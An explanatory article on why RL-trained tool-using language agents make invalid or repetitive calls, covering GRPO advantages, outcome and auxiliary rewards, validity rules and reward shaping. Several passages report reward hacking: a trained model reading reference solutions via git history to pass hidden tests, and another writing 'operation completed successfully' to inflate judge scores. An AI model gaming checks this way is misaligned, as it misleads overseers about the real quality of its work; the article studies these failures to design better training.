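# Invalid and repetitive tool calls in reinforcement-learning agents, and rule-based constraints as a remedy

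## How is a tool-using agent trained, and what counts as a bad tool call?

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to other software, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or an airline's booking system. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which usually contains the tool's name and some arguments in JSON (a plain-text format for data). An ordinary program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. Developers often teach models to use tools by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

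Agents trained this way still make many bad calls. They send requests that no tool can carry out, repeat searches, or fetch information that the answer doesn't use. As Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO*, the waste from such a call accumulates, because the reply stays in the context and the model has to process it again on every later turn. One remedy is to have a program check each call against a hand-written rule and include the result in the training signal. Whether this helps depends on what the check can establish and how the training signal reaches an individual call.

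### One rollout, from prompt to reward

An agent might be asked how many metres taller the Burj Khalifa is than the Eiffel Tower. It has two tools, `search` and `calculate`. Its prompt contains the question, formatting instructions, and a schema for each tool. Each schema gives the tool's name, a description, and its arguments with their types. The schema for `calculate` requires one string argument, `expression`.

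The model writes some brief reasoning and then a call: `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "Burj Khalifa height"}}`. Special markers separate the call from the surrounding text, and generation pauses. The next steps vary little between systems. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model to use a Python interpreter. At the end of each turn, their software looks for a marked call, parses the JSON and sends the code to a separate execution service. The service returns the program's output, a notice of success without output, an error message or a timeout notice. If the JSON does not parse, the model receives an error message instead of a tool's reply. In every case, the software adds the response to the context and the model continues generating.

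In the tower task, the first search returns 828 metres and the second returns 330. The model calls `calculate` with `828 - 330` and gives its final answer, 498. This complete attempt, including the model's text, its calls and the tools' replies, is called a rollout, or in many papers a "trajectory". A rollout can also end when the agent runs out of steps or time. *ToolMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of mathematics problems with Python tools, allows 16 steps and 120 seconds per question, and 60 seconds per call.

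A malformed call does not have to end the attempt. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to search while they reason. When a turn contains neither a proper search request nor an answer, their software appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the attempt continue. The only penalty is that the mistake uses up one of a fixed number of actions.

A rollout contains text from both the model and its tools, but only the model's text should count in training. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved passages to exclude them from the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that without such a mask, training teaches the model to mimic tool outputs.

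### Rewards and the GRPO advantage

After the rollout, a program scores it. An outcome reward depends only on the final result. Shang and colleagues give 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for any other, so an agent that reports 498 earns 1 whether it made three calls or thirteen. An outcome reward can also give partial credit, as ReSearch, another search system, does for answers that share words with the reference, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

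An auxiliary reward is anything a designer adds to the main reward, such as a bonus for a well-formed call or a deduction for a repeated one. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) tries two such bonuses, one for correct format and one for relevant search results. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) score the calls themselves. They give one point for output with all its parts in the right order, and between −3 and 3 points for how closely the tool names, argument names and argument values match a reference. They can do this because their training data contain the correct calls for every step, whereas ordinary question-answering data contain only the answer.

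A widely used method for updating the model from this score is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task *G* times, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reward of rollout *i*, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the *G* rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens (the word fragments a model generates) more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose only one of four rollouts at the tower task succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58.

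Under an outcome reward, every token that the model wrote in a rollout normally receives the same advantage. Suppose the successful agent first called a tool that does not exist, read the error message, and recovered. Its invalid call receives an advantage of 1.73, as does the correct subtraction that followed. A good search in one of the failed rollouts receives −0.58. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an alternative, process supervision, which requires a way to score each reasoning step. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that end at or after it.

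Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small penalty affect a rollout's advantage as much as failing the task. If all four rollouts answer correctly, their outcome rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no learning signal. (Qian and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If one of them then loses 0.1 for a repeated call, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the penalised rollout has an advantage of −1.73. A rollout that failed the task while the other three in its group succeeded would have the same advantage. GRPO preserves the order and relative spacing of the rewards within a group but discards their absolute scale.

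### Eight kinds of bad call

An invalid call is one that the software cannot carry out as written. A repetitive call repeats an earlier one and brings no new information. Some calls are neither invalid nor repetitive but still achieve nothing. All three kinds can occur in the tower task.

| Kind | Example | What a program can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable | `{"name": "calculate", "arguments": {"expression": "828 - 330"` with the closing braces missing | Certain: the parser fails |
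| Schema-breaking | `calculate` with an argument named `formula`, and no `expression` | Certain: a required field is missing |
| Unknown tool | A call to `wikipedia`, which is not on the list | Certain: the name has no match |
| Execution error | `calculate` with `828 - eiffel`, an undefined name | Certain that the call failed, uncertain why |
| Timeout | `calculate` with `9**9**9**9` | Certain, once someone sets a limit |
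| Exact repeat | `search` for "Burj Khalifa height" a second time | Certain that the calls match, uncertain that the second was useless |
| Near repeat | `search` for "height of Burj Khalifa" after "Burj Khalifa height" | Only relative to a chosen threshold |
| Unneeded call | `search` for the Burj Khalifa's architect | Needs judgement |

Checking for the errors in the top three rows requires only the call and the list of tools. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes such a checker, which tests for required fields, types and permitted values before anything runs. Even for these errors, the same string can be valid in one system and invalid in another, because systems apply different rules. This checker drops unknown top-level fields and lets the rest of the call through, while the parser in *ToolMATH* tries strict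 JSON first and then a more permissive reading.

An execution error shows that a call failed, but the fault may lie with the model or with a server that was down. A failed call can still be useful. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, reports no significant correlation between a model's overall success rate and the frequency of its execution errors, and suggests that error messages may help a model understand how a tool works. The same analysis finds, however, that most models do worse in runs with tool-calling errors than in error-free runs. Both findings could hold, since harder tasks probably produce more errors and more failures. Agents can also call tools in the wrong order. *CostBench* (2025) records agents that call a tool before an earlier step has produced the input it needs, and these premature calls dominate its failure cases. A program can catch them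 in advance only if someone has specified which tools depend on which.

Repeating an identical tool call can be useful if the result may have changed. Choi and colleagues store each result under the tool's name and its arguments, after sorting the fields and normalising the numbers, and answer an identical call from the store. That suits mathematics, where the same input always gives the same output, but it suits a mailbox much less well. *MEMTRACK* (2025), which tests agents across simulated workplace platforms, counts as redundant a case in which an agent lists its unread messages at its 11th call and again at its 23rd. Whether the second call was pointless depends on whether new messages could have arrived, which the text of the two calls does not show.

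To detect near repeats, a designer has to choose thresholds. Ye and colleagues count two calls as near-duplicates when they use the same tool, their arguments have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 (shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens), and the later reply has a similarity of at least 0.9 with some earlier one. *ModalSearcher* (2026) counts a search as repeated when the similarity score between the two queries exceeds 0.9 and at least three of the five results overlap. The first rule misses the obvious repeat in the table's example. With words as tokens, "Burj Khalifa height" and "height of Burj Khalifa" share three words out of four, a similarity of only 0.75. In their training reward, Ye and colleagues apply an extra penalty only to exact matches, which they call the unambiguous case.

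Unneeded calls are the most common kind of bad call in their data, and the hardest for a rule to catch. They gave a judge model 221 rollouts from two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks. The judge found at least one call to delete or merge in 82.8% of the rollouts, and marked 68.0% of all calls as removable. In a later set of 7,964 calls, the near-duplicate rule flagged 1,307, and the judge marked 99.8% of those as removable. The rule is therefore precise, but by the judge's labels it misses many removable calls. The judge marked 61.0% of the untrained model's calls in that set as removable, far more calls than the rule flagged for all the models together.

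These percentages warrant some caution because the judge in the later set was given the reference answer and the whole rollout. *ET-Agent* (2026) sets up its judge in the same way, and it counts as ineffective any call that returns an irrelevant or unhelpful result. By that standard, a search that finds nothing useful is a bad call even if it was sensible to try at the time.

The table omits two failures. The first is a call that parses, fits the schema and runs but is still wrong, such as `calculate` with `828 + 330`. The second is a needed call that the agent never makes, which cannot be found by inspecting the calls it did make. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises ToolScan, a set of seven error types that includes this second failure as "insufficient calls".

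A validity rule is a programmed check on a call or rollout that needs no human or model judgement. It therefore covers the upper part of the table well but the bottom hardly at all. Designers can use the result to apply a soft penalty, which the reward for success can outweigh, or a hard constraint reward, which can cancel the rollout's entire reward after a violation. Action masking gives invalid actions zero probability before the agent chooses, so the call needs no check afterwards.

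### What reward hacking is, and what it is not

It is tempting to file all of this under reward hacking. Most of it does not belong there.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal definition concerns pairs of reward functions. Write *J*₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π (a way of behaving) earns under the proxy, and *J*₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

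$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

One example is a robot that should clean three equally valuable rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. If it cleans only the attic, its proxy reward and true reward are both 1. If it cleans only the other two rooms, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 2, so the worse policy earns the higher proxy reward.

A reward for tool use might give 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for each valid call. An agent that makes three valid calls and is right 90% of the time would average 1.2, while one that pads its work to ten valid calls and is right 60% of the time would average 1.6. If training moves from the first agent to the second, that is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the agent exploits the bonus for calls at the expense of correct answers. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all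 stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant. Knowing that a reward is hackable is therefore less useful than knowing whether training finds the bad policy.

An agent whose errors merely go unpenalised does not meet the definition, which requires the proxy reward to be strictly higher for the worse policy. Under an outcome reward, a correct rollout receives 1 whether it contains two failed calls or none. Shang and colleagues observed that, as a result, failed calls in correctly answered rollouts became rarer at first and then levelled off well above zero. The distinction can be less clear when failed calls accompany a gain in accuracy. If an agent gains a point of accuracy by making twenty failing calls, its reward rises, but a user who pays for each call may well consider the agent worse.

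*Deep Research* (2025), a survey, lists the usual signs of training collapse: a gradual or abrupt drop in reward, invalid responses, less varied output, and exploding gradients (updates far too large to be useful). Since the reward falls, broken calls during a collapse are a symptom of failing optimisation and do not benefit the agent. Accounts of the cause differ. *SimpleTIR* (2025) points to improbable tokens in later turns, which can sustain large gradients. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) finds that naive training can over-amplify control tokens and so disrupt the structure of tool use.

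The distinction matters because the two problems need different fixes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports both. Training collapsed when many samples shared a long opening, and taking a single turn from each rollout fixed this. The model also learned to raise its scores from a judge model by writing phrases such as "operation completed successfully" in its output. One fix for this was to base part of the reward on a rule-based correctness check, which such phrases cannot influence.

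Some runs have both problems. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional bonus for using fewer calls, and it stopped making calls altogether while its success rate in training fell. They identify two causes. First, the bonus encourages the model to make no calls, which is a fault in the reward. Second, once every rollout in a group makes the same number of calls, the advantage has no difference in call counts to compare, so the bonus no longer pushes the model toward more or fewer calls.

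## Why does rewarding only the final answer leave bad tool calls in place?

Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so an outcome reward cannot separate the good tool calls in an attempt from the bad ones. It also doesn't favour a correct attempt without bad calls over a correct attempt with them, as four attempts at the tower question show.

### Credit for the whole attempt

| Rollout | Tool calls | Result | Reward | Advantage |
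|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three, and all of them run | 498, correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | Four, of which three fail | 498, correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | Two, and both run | 502, wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | Four, of which three fail | No answer | 0 | −1 |

Rollout A searches for both heights and subtracts them. In B, the model recalls the heights from memory and needs four tries to get `calculate` to run. In C, it makes two sensible searches but then gets the subtraction wrong without calling `calculate`. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. B's three failed calls get the same advantage as A's valid ones, so the update doesn't favor either rollout over the other.

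The length of a rollout also affects how much weight each of its tokens gets in training. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each rollout, then over the group. If the clean rollout A has 200 tokens and the messy rollout B has 600, the two count equally overall, but each token in B gets a third of the weight of a token in A. For their own model, Shang and colleagues instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token then has the same weight, so B counts three times as much as A.

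Some pressure against failed calls remains, because rollouts like D contain them too. If broken calls usually go with wrong answers, training should discourage them more than it reinforces them over many groups. But Shang and colleagues at Microsoft Research found that, under plain GRPO, the share of failing calls in correctly answered rollouts fell at first, then settled near 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and near 10% for Qwen3-14B, two of Alibaba's open models. Even when the answer is right, these failures waste tokens on repairing code that the model could have used on the problem.

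When the same researchers kept the 0-or-1 reward but favoured the cleaner correct rollouts for training, the share of failing calls went on falling, so the plateau was not the limit of what the models could do. The measurement doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were useful. Running a doubtful piece of code may be a good use of tokens if the model learns from the error message.

### Tool use survives where it raises the score

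An outcome reward does favour whichever produces more correct answers, calling tools or not calling them. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PRIOR* with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and has two tools, one for zooming in and one for running Python. They first trained three versions of the model on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), using a different set of 2,000 examples for each. Every set included the same 500 examples without tools. The other 1,500 made one call each in the "Low" set, two or three in "Medium", and at least four in "High". All three models then received the same GRPO training, which rewarded only the answer and ran for 32 updates, with 512 questions per update and five rollouts per question.

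| Starting examples | Attempts that used a tool, before → after GRPO | Final accuracy with tools available | Final accuracy with tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.7% → 75.0% | 67.67% | 67.66% |
| Medium | 58.5% → 20.8% | 67.66% | 70.56% |
| High | 50.6% → 5.4% | 66.24% | 68.90% |

With tools available, the three models end within 1.5 points of each other. One calls a tool in three quarters of its attempts and another in about one in nineteen. The model trained on the most tool calls almost completely stopped calling tools. The Low model kept calling them, but the calls added almost nothing to its accuracy.

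Hu and colleagues explain the difference with an idealised model of training on a single question. Each possible rollout has a probability, which grows at the rate *R* − *A*, where *R* is the rollout's reward (0 or 1) and *A* is the current average success rate. Let *I* be the probability that an attempt uses a tool, *C* the success rate of attempts that do, and *D* the success rate of attempts that don't. Adding up the growth of all the tool-using rollouts gives *I*(*C* − *A*). Since *A* = *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*, this becomes

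$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

Tool use increases when it is more accurate than answering directly, decreases when it is less accurate, and stays constant when the two are equal. Before GRPO, the High model scored 43.45% with tools available and 63.52% without them. (These figures aren't exactly *C* and *D*, because a model with tools available can still answer directly.) The quickest way for the model to gain accuracy was to stop using tools. In the same equations, *C* also rises over time, so a model can get better at using a tool even as it uses the tool less.

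The High model's calls could have become useful. Its training examples averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the Low set. Hu and colleagues kept only the High examples with the most reasoning per call, about a quarter of the training text, and repeated them to keep the total amount of training roughly equal. After the same GRPO training, the model scored 69.75% with tools and 68.57% without, so the tools now helped. Longer reasoning explains only part of the improvement, because a model trained on a random selection from the High set, matched for source, tool, number of calls and total length, scored 68.39%, which is more than half of the improvement. The reward was the same in every run, and whether the model kept using tools depended on how it had used them before GRPO training.

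The answer-only stage also did not reliably improve the calls that remained. A judge model, GPT-6.1-Sol, assessed whether each call in a sample used a suitable tool with suitable arguments. During GRPO training, the High model's share of suitable calls rose from 37.6% to 57.1% on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, but fell from 33.3% to 21.5% on another set, MathVista. These samples were probably small, since most percentages in a companion measure are multiples of 1/32.

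The equation is not specific to tools, so *I* can instead stand for the probability that a rollout contains a failed call, with *C* and *D* as the success rates with and without one. Failed calls then become rarer as long as they lower the chance of success. As a model learns to read error messages and repair its code, the gap between *C* and *D* closes, and training stops reducing failed calls.

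In this model, training does not favor correct rollouts without failed calls over correct rollouts with them. All correct rollouts have *R* = 1, so their probabilities grow at the same rate and their proportions never change. Suppose that 15% of correct rollouts and 50% of wrong ones contain a failed call. As accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, the share of all rollouts containing one falls from 36% to 18.5%, even though the share among correct rollouts is still 15%. A researcher who counts errors only across all rollouts would miss that the correct ones have not improved.

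The early decline that Shang and colleagues observed within correct rollouts must therefore come from something the idealised model leaves out, most likely generalisation. A real network uses the same parameters for every rollout, so training that makes a syntax error less likely in failed attempts also makes it less likely in successful ones.

### Tools called for the wrong reason

A call can run without error and still have no purpose. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*, 2026) tested whether answer-only training can teach a model to call a tool because of irrelevant text in its prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from Python. In each run, they attached one cue to all the questions of one kind, such as a fake source tag, `WEB_INDEX_742`, in front of every factual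 question. They then gave the model new mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the search rate was 40.1% with the source tag and 0.9% without it. On the harder DeepMath problems, it was 22.6% with the tag and 2.7% without it. Two other cues, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets and an instruction to put the answer between special tags, raised the search rate by 7.7 to 21.7 percentage points. Accuracy barely differed where the gap in search rate was largest. On GSM8K, the model trained with the source tag scored 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6% with the answer-format instruction, but that instruction also changes what the model has to write, so the extra searches may not have caused the drop.

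This fault differs from the one in rollout B. No mathematics problem carried the cue during training, so the cue never led to a pointless search that the reward could discourage. "Search when the question asks for a fact" and "search when the tag is there" fitted the training data equally well. Yang and colleagues also varied how consistently the answer-format cue appeared with factual questions. Searching on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when every question with the cue was factual, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. These runs still rewarded only the answer, so enough counterexamples in the data removed the habit without any auxiliary reward.

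When the mathematics problems carried cues suggesting Python, the model's use of Python on factual questions did not clearly change. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to search well but not to use Python well, and they suggest that a model learns a shortcut only for a tool it already uses reliably. Over 30 training steps, accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics. The meaning of the cue also matters, since Python-like cues on the factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points. The evidence that skill with the tool matters is thin, because search was the well-learned tool in every run, so the effect of skill can't be separated from the effect of the tool itself, and each condition was run only once.

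Their remedy is a reward for each decision to call a tool:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls}).$$

Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, receives the original question and the tool's type and input, and labels a call unnecessary if it judges that a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. The task reward is 0 or 1, so two unnecessary calls cancel the reward for a correct answer, and a third brings the total below the reward for a wrong answer with no calls. With this reward, searching on the mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less in every condition, without a substantial drop in accuracy.

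These results come only from mathematics tests, where searching is hardly ever right. A model that had stopped searching would have done just as well on them, so they don't show that the trained model still searches when it should. The judge's instructions also class double-checking as unnecessary, which penalises an agent for running a second program to verify its answer. The penalty depends on a model's judgement, so it is not a validity rule in the sense used here.

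### Repetition that reinforces itself

Answer-only training can also narrow what a model does. If the model finds a line of reasoning or a type of call that works on many tasks, training makes that pattern more likely, so it appears in more of the next rollouts and earns more reward there. The attempts at a given task grow more alike until their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. By then, the attempts rarely include a better alternative for the model to learn from.

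*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training small Qwen2.5 models on three simple games and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one game, a gambling task, the model chooses between two options with names such as Teacher and Engineer. Early in training it reasoned in varied ways about what the names might imply for the payoffs, but later it repeated a fixed template. The paper calls this the "Echo Trap". Performance on this task and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, improved at first and then collapsed, but performance on WebShop did not collapse.

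The spread of rewards within a group often fell before performance collapsed. One run on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, used PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. In that run, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was close to its best, and the average reward collapsed only at step 90. Spikes in update size came last, and the runs rarely recovered from them.

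The model's written reasoning also shrank, from about 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps in Sokoban. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible, because coherent reasoning and lucky trial and error receive the same reward. It is less clear whether the model lost anything of value. A version trained to act without writing out its reasoning solved 20.7% of Sokoban puzzles, against 21.5% for the version that reasoned, and it did better on a variant with unfamiliar symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). These results are indirect evidence about tool calls, because the models repeated their reasoning, not tool calls, and the reward included a penalty of 0.1 for badly formatted output, so it did not depend only on the outcome.

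Researchers often watch for such a collapse by tracking entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show how this can mislead. A model may reason in many different wordings about one task and yet use the same set of wordings for every task. They call this template collapse. Write *X* for the prompt and everything that has happened so far, and *Z* for the reasoning that follows. The total variety of the reasoning then splits into two parts:

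$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) measures how much the reasoning depends on the task, and *H*(*Z* | *X*) measures how much it varies when the task stays the same. The usual monitors track *H*(*Z* | *X*), which can stay high while the mutual information falls towards zero. To estimate the mutual information, Wang and colleagues calculate how probable a piece of reasoning is under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is specific to its task, it should be most probable under its own prompt. After a complete collapse this happens only by chance, or once in 64 tries for a batch of 64 prompts. Across their runs, the best such estimate had a modest correlation of +0.39 with task success, while entropy correlated in the wrong direction, at between −0.11 and −0.14. A search agent with this fault might open every task with the same kind of query in different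 words. Rules against near repeats would miss this because they only compare calls within one rollout.

The proposed cause is a weak training signal. Many training objectives contain a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and an entropy bonus, which keeps its output varied. Both act in the same way on every prompt. The part of the update that comes from the task depends on differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. For a prompt *x*, its size is at most a constant times the standard deviation of those rewards:

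$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)}.$$

If all the attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus dominate the update and push the model towards reasoning that would suit any prompt. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards, the part of the update that came from the task reward grew with the variance, while the part that came from the penalty and bonus stayed flat.

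The inequality assumes that the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so tiny differences in reward can produce advantages as large as those from big differences. This may explain why task updates remained considerable even for the prompts with the lowest reward variance, where they carried almost no useful information. More direct evidence comes from four training runs, each restricted to one quarter of the prompts. Success declined steadily from the run with the most varied rewards to the run with the least varied. Dropping low-variance prompts also raised the average peak success of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO from 67.6% to 74.5% on four tasks, with no change to the reward.

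### When the headline score misleads

In several of these experiments, someone watching only the success rate would have noticed the problem late or hardly at all. Bad behaviour can also raise the score. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plans and analyses the training runs of other models. One of these runs trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair faults in software repositories, with hidden tests deciding whether a repair worked. The first trained version looked like a breakthrough because it passed on 48.80% of its attempts, compared with 30.19% for the untrained model.

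The rollouts showed that the model was using `git log` and `git show` to read the reference solutions in the repository's history. Once the history was cleaned, this version scored 31.04%, and nearly all of the apparent gain turned out to have come from the leak.

The Git calls were valid, ran correctly, and returned new information that helped the model pass the tests, so a check for invalid or repetitive calls would have missed them. Unlike the failed calls in rollout B, they are reward hacking in the strict sense, because copying the solution earned a higher score than an honest attempt at the repair but was less useful to anyone who wanted a model that can fix software. Inspecting the commands the model ran exposed them.

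Chen and colleagues eventually supplemented the reward of 1 for passing the hidden tests with three smaller rewards: 0.1 for following instructions, as judged by a model, 0.1 for searching before editing, and 0.15 for testing after an edit. Their final version reached 38.16%, whereas a path that selected versions mainly by their scores stopped improving at 33.33%. The two paths also differed in how the system filtered groups and diagnosed failures, so we can't credit the improvement to the smaller rewards alone.

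### The case for outcome-only training

Some researchers think other faults in training cause problems that are blamed on the outcome reward. In *ToRL* (2025), Li, Zou and Liu saw ineffective code decline even without a penalty. *Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) argues that outcome-only training can suffice even for tasks that take dozens of turns. It attributes the trouble to training rollouts that misrepresent what the agent will have to do, because developers cut episodes short, remove the hardest tasks, make too few attempts at each task, or reuse attempts from an older version of the model.

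The argument about too few attempts is easy to check. With a reward of 0 or 1, a group teaches the model something only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts is mixed is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

If an agent solves a hard task with probability *p* = 0.05 per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of eight attempts and 81% in a group of 32. Reaching 90% takes about 45 attempts. When a small group does contain a success, it is often the only one. Its advantage in a group of *n* attempts is then √(*n* − 1), or about 2.6 in a group of eight, compared with −0.38 for each failure. If that successful attempt contains three broken calls, the update strongly reinforces them.

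Larger groups would reduce this accidental reinforcement of harmless errors. A broken call that doesn't affect the outcome appears in both successful and failed attempts, so with more attempts its gains and losses come closer to cancelling. But larger groups still wouldn't create any preference for the clean rollout A over the messy rollout B.

The recipe in *Explore More, Drift Less* combines large groups with the hardest tasks, trains only on fresh rollouts, and adds a light KL penalty to stop the model from drifting. Qwen3-14B trained this way completed 86.9% of the normal tasks and 67.6% of the challenge tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python to operate simulated everyday apps and automatic tests check the result. This topped the public leaderboard in February 2026 and was more than 50 points above the same model before training. The same principles raised Qwen3.5-9B's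 score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by 16.6 points.

These strong results count against the view that long tasks require auxiliary rewards, but they are only success rates. A model can complete 86.9% of its tasks and still make many failing calls along the way, and each failing call in a completed task would have received full credit.

Papers also disagree about the KL penalty. *RAGEN* reports longer stable training without it, and *RAGEN-2* counts it among the pressures that erase differences between tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* treats it as necessary to limit drift when the model revisits a small pool of tasks many times. Shang and colleagues removed the penalty to encourage exploration. Their 14-billion-parameter model peaked at step 510, then both the model and its rewards collapsed with further training. They tried a higher sampling temperature, longer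 responses, more tool turns and a reset of the optimiser, among other things, but none of these helped. They suspect that the model had reached the limit of its capacity. Removing the KL penalty may also have let the model drift, and restoring it is not among the fixes they list.

Most of the remaining conflict between the findings disappears once success and clean tool use are measured separately. An outcome reward discourages bad tool calls only when they make success less likely. If a failed call uses up scarce turns or derails the solution, it should become rare without any penalty, which is consistent with the decline in *ToRL*. If it uses only a few tokens and the model recovers easily, it can persist indefinitely, as it did in the correct rollouts of Shang and colleagues. The pointless searches in *Spurious Tool Use* came instead from the training data, and a more varied mix of questions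 was enough to address them.

A direct test would train the same model with the same answer-only reward in groups of eight and of 32, under both a generous and a tight limit on turns, and record the share of failing calls in correct rollouts. If the plateau vanished with the larger groups, distorted sampling would have been the cause. If it fell only under the tight limit, the turns used up by a mistake would matter more than the size of the group. If it stayed near 10% or 15% in all four runs while accuracy rose, cleaner tool use would require either the reward or the choice of training rollouts to distinguish rollout A from rollout B.

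## What do agents learn when the reward pays for calling tools?

If rewarding the final answer doesn't eliminate bad calls, a designer can reward the calls as well. Designers usually do this to give the model practice, since a model that rarely tries a tool won't learn to use it. But if the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, it may earn more reward that way than by finishing the task. Researchers encountered this problem long before they trained language models to use tools.

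### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, and collected the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

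Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which gives 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent that moves back and forth between two positions then gains 1 every two moves. With no time limit, it can collect more reward that way than by going to the goal.

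The paper behind those slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), describes a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. An action *a* that takes the agent from *s* to *s*′ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards (γ = 1 means no discounting). Take γ = 1 and give the four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3. The round trip adds nothing, and the agent is left with the cost of two moves. Longer loops come to nothing as well, because the agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses the same amount when it leaves.

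Over a whole attempt of *T* steps, the same cancellation leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If every attempt finishes in one common end state with a potential of zero, the added rewards total −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent did in between. Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting point, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that because this holds for all policies, a nearly optimal policy under the new reward is also nearly optimal under the old one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

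A bonus that doesn't change which policy is best can still help an agent find that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potentials. In effect, the learner starts from the designer's guess, which experience can then correct.

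### Where a bonus per call loses the guarantee

A tool-using agent can't circle back to an earlier state, because its state is everything in its context and each repeated search makes the context longer. A bonus of 0.1 per call fits the potential-based shaping formula at first. If Φ is 0.1 times the number of calls so far and γ = 1, each call raises the potential by 0.1, which equals the bonus.

The guarantee fails at the end of the attempt. It requires all attempts to finish with the same potential, so an agent that has made ten calls would have to lose 1.0 of reward when it gives its answer, and an agent that has made three would have to lose 0.3. An ordinary bonus per call deducts nothing, so a longer rollout ends with more reward.

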